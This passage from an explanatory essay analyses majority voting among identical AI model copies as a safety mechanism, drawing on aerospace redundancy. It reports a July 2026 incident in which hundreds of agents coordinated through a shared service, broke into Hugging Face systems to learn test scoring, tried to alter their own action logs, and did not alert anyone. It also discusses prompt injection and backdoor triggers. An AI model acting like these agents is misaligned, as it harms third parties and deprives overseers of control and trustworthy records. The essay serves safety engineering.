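A reset also erases what a copy has learned. A copy that changed its answer because it found a real mistake looks the same to the voter as one that somebody misled. If all the copies read the same news, or their developer retrains them on the same data, they may drift together. The operator would then have to compare them with a stored original, because comparing them with one another would not reveal the drift.

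Sampling error is the closest AI equivalent of a random hardware fault, and the measured gains from voting come from reducing it. Voting strengthens the model's existing tendency. If each copy refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, a majority of five refuses it 99% of the time. If each copy refuses only 40% of the time, the majority refuses 32% of the time, so voting makes the system less safe.

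Where doing nothing is safe, an operator can require all five copies to approve an action. If each copy refuses a harmful request only 40% of the time, the request gets through 8% of the time under this rule, compared with 68% under a majority rule. But the stricter rule also blocks a harmless action 23% of the time if each copy approves it 95% of the time. Li and Hai found that the choice of rule makes little difference when the copies nearly always agree.

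### Faults in what the copies read

Two copies that fetch the same web page a minute apart may receive different versions, and an attacker who controls the page can send different versions on purpose. Healthy copies may then disagree, and a rule that excludes the minority would remove some of them, just as the Shuttle's rules could remove healthy computers after the diode cracked. The flight engineers' solution also works here. The copies can exchange what they received before they answer, or the operator can save one version of the page and give it to all of them.

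When all the copies read the same version, they also all see anything misleading in it. An attacker can hide instructions in a document so that a model treats them as orders from its user, a technique known as prompt injection. Voting gives some protection if the trick works only occasionally. A wording that misleads 40% of copies misleads a majority of five 32% of the time, but one that misleads 80% does so 94% of the time. An attacker who can run the same model can try different wordings until one misleads nearly every copy. In the 777 case, no attacker chose the accelerometer data that the computers accepted.

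Giving each copy a different paraphrase might defeat a trick that depends on exact wording, much as small changes to the input sometimes kept Knight and Leveson's programs from failing. Paraphrasing would not help against a plausible but false document, because every paraphrase would repeat the false claim.

### Faults that every copy inherits

Training can leave a flaw in the weights, such as a mistaken belief or a goal that differs slightly from the one the developer intended. Someone who tampers with the training data could also plant a hidden trigger in every copy, so that they all behave normally until they meet a particular phrase or date. As with the 787's counter, a long record of agreement gives no warning, because the copies agree both before and after the fault takes effect.

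Whether voting helps depends on how many copies meet the trigger. A trigger phrase in one copy's private conversation affects only that copy, and the others outvote it, but a trigger date affects every copy. Copies voting on the same request normally have to read the same text, so a trigger in that text also reaches all of them.

Voting also makes an inherited flaw harder to repair. If an engineer corrects a mistaken goal in one copy, that copy disagrees with the others, and the voter treats the correction as a fault. Restarting the copies does not help, because they reload the same weights. The engineer has to change most of the copies at once or change the stored original. An institution built to keep its goals for a million years would be designed to make both difficult, and its error correction would preserve bad goals as reliably as good ones.

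Even a correct goal can fail in a new situation. Suppose a system's goal is to protect the citizens of a country, and the country later splits in two. The goal file is intact and nobody has tampered with the copies, but they must now decide who counts as a citizen. Because they have the same weights, they are likely to favour the same interpretation, even if the founders would have rejected it. Lala and Harper's distinction between congruent and valid inputs also applies to goals, since the copies can agree on a wrong interpretation. Ariane 5's two inertial units likewise followed their specification on a flight that the specification did not cover.

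If five copies split three to two, the model probably has no settled answer, and the operator can ask a person to decide. A model with a settled but wrong interpretation would produce a unanimous vote, which would give the operator no such warning.

### The limit set by shared errors

A simple example shows how the two groups of faults combine. Suppose that on 0.1% of decisions something misleads every copy, and on the rest each copy has a separate 1% chance of error. With five copies and a majority vote, the system fails when the shared error occurs or when at least three copies make their own errors. With s as the shared rate and p as the local rate, the probability of failure is

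s + (1 − s)[10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵].

For s = 0.001 and p = 0.01, this comes to 0.00101, or 1.01 failures per 1,000 decisions.

| Copies voting | Failures per 1,000 decisions from local errors | Total failures per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.99 | 10.99 |
| 3 | 0.298 | 1.298 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 7 | 0.0003 | 1.0003 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 1.000 |

Five voting copies fail about 11 times less often than one copy, and adding 95 more prevents only about one further failure per 100,000 decisions. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 9%, the share of a single copy's failures that come from shared faults. With five copies voting, halving the local error rate lowers total failures from 1.010 to 1.001 per 1,000 decisions, while halving the shared error rate lowers them to 0.510.

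The rates are invented, and real errors don't divide so neatly, since some questions mislead most copies but not all. The example still shows why a system meant to last a very long time needs a low shared error rate. At one shared error per 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one in 1,000 separate decisions is 63%. If a shared error rewrites the stored goals, error correction will preserve the rewritten version.

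### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, most of them running the same model, joined an attack nobody had asked them to carry out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave one another messages through a service they all used to install software, and from there they reached the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face.

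OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had unintentionally given many agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

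Among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. If those agents had voted the way they acted, the majority in favour of attacking would have been at least nine to one. Many of them had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked for consent to email a dataset's owner, and did not send the email after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did so.

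The agents also shared a false belief that the scoring would examine how they had obtained their answers. They had concluded this from reading the published paper on the test, and they put great effort into defeating the check. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check and that the agents could have passed much more easily. Days of discussion among hundreds of copies did not correct the mistake.

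They also developed parts of a voting system. They used messages marked "hold" and "veto" to manage shared equipment, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. After cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, so that other agents could not pose as them. Lamport and colleagues had shown that unforgeable signatures make agreement easier. The signatures helped these agents coordinate but did not test whether their plan was acceptable.

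But the agents never formally voted on the attack, and their judgements were not independent. They read one another's messages, and one gave "peers doing it" as part of its reason for continuing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, a news report on the incident, quotes the company as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. However, METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers and 25 were following another agent's assignment. Many may therefore have made the same choice without much persuasion because they shared a task and weights.

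Separating these causes would require putting the same decision to fresh copies that had no contact with one another. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident. The agents were not a random sample either, since those with impossible tasks were more likely to find the message board, and tens of thousands of others never took part. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is therefore not an error rate for voters. The incident does show that having hundreds of copies in a system does not guarantee that they will restrain one another. It also suggests that copies in such a vote can safely exchange inputs but should give their verdicts before seeing any others.

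METR had the same problem in its own investigation, where it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a disguised change to a Hugging Face repository was malicious. When METR asked another to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern. The human researchers disagreed with both, and could not rule out that the model had misled them elsewhere.

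### A dissimilar backup and an outside reference

Flight engineers dealt with shared faults by adding a system that did not share them. The closest AI equivalent of the Shuttle's backup flight system (BFS) would be a model from a different developer, trained on different data. Such a model would not carry a trigger planted in the first one's weights, and it might interpret a new situation differently. The measured correlations between models suggest that it would still make many of the same mistakes. In the July incident, instances of two models, both from OpenAI, joined the attack.

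The backup can be an ordinary program instead of another large model. Orion's backup software and the A320's secondary computers are both simpler than the systems they back up. An ordinary program could refuse any payment above a set amount, or block all connections outside an approved list, whatever the AI copies decided. It would miss harmful decisions that stayed within its limits, but engineers could test it thoroughly, and persuasive text would not affect it.

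Adding a different model to help preserve a goal reduces shared faults, but the two models will not interpret the same written goal in exactly the same way, so the system loses the exactness that made identical copies attractive. The operator also has to test and update two systems, and a change to one can break its connection with the other, as happened on the Shuttle in 1983.

An outside reference avoids this problem where one exists. If copies disagree about whether a program works, the operator can run it. If they all agree on the temperature in a building, a thermometer can show that they are wrong. Goals and values are harder to check this way. A written statement of the founders' intentions can serve as a reference, but someone has to interpret it, and if the interpreter is another copy of the same model, it will have the same fault.

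The voters must also be unable to change the reference. The agents in the July incident worked on ways to alter the records of their own actions to make improper answers look legitimate. METR found that they had succeeded in small tests in about 7% of the transcripts. A reviewer who relied only on those records would have been checking the agents against evidence they could edit.

### A switch in human hands

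An AI system could have a switch that only people control, like the one the Shuttle's crew had. It protects against shared faults only if the copies cannot disable it and people learn about a problem in time. OpenAI's staff had alarms but misjudged them. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test. Responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board the agents were using, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

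After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company took the affected service offline, changed its controls, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's main systems took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. People could have stopped the agents at any point in those weeks, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

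Speed makes this harder. The agents posted about ten messages and files a minute for five days, far too many for a few people to read, and having another AI model summarize them brings back the problem METR had. A switch is more useful if it is connected to a simple alarm, such as one that goes off whenever an agent contacts an outside system that the task does not require.

Whoever holds the switch can stop the copies or replace their weights, and so can correct an inherited flaw or install worse goals. For an institution designed for lock-in, that person's intervention is the "intelligent action" that could end it. Requiring several people to agree reduces the danger from any one person, though people who share an employer or a source of information can also make the same mistake.

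### Whom to believe when two systems disagree

A disagreement between two systems does not show which one is wrong, and counting votes is misleading if one side consists of identical copies. For errors the copies share, a hundred votes from one model should carry no more weight than one vote from another.

Suppose the hundred copies are wrong together once in 1,000 decisions, as in the earlier example, and a simpler backup is wrong once in 20. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the two systems' errors are independent, the systems will disagree on about 5% of decisions, and the backup will be wrong in 98% of those cases. An operator who always sided with the copies would therefore nearly always be right, but would get no benefit from the backup.

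The operator could instead stop at every disagreement, as an Airbus flight control computer disconnects itself when its two channels differ. A wrong decision would then get through only when both systems were wrong, or once in 20,000 decisions. But the operator would have to stop about once every 20 decisions, with 53 false alarms for every real one, and the people answering the alarms may well start to ignore them. If the backup was also misled on half of the decisions that misled the copies, a wrong decision would get through once in 2,000 decisions.

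Limiting the backup to irreversible actions makes the system stop less often. If 1 decision in 100 is irreversible, it stops about once in 2,000 decisions, but the backup does not catch reversible mistakes. This approach works only if the decisions are sorted correctly, and the copies themselves are poorly suited to sorting them.

Some systems cannot stop safely. When Shuttle crews were in doubt, they stayed with the primary software, which was reasonable if the primary was more reliable and switching was irreversible. The same policy for AI copies would favour the majority in most disputes, including the rare ones in which every copy had the same fault. The operator can do better only with evidence from outside both systems, such as a measurement or a test result, and enough time to obtain it.
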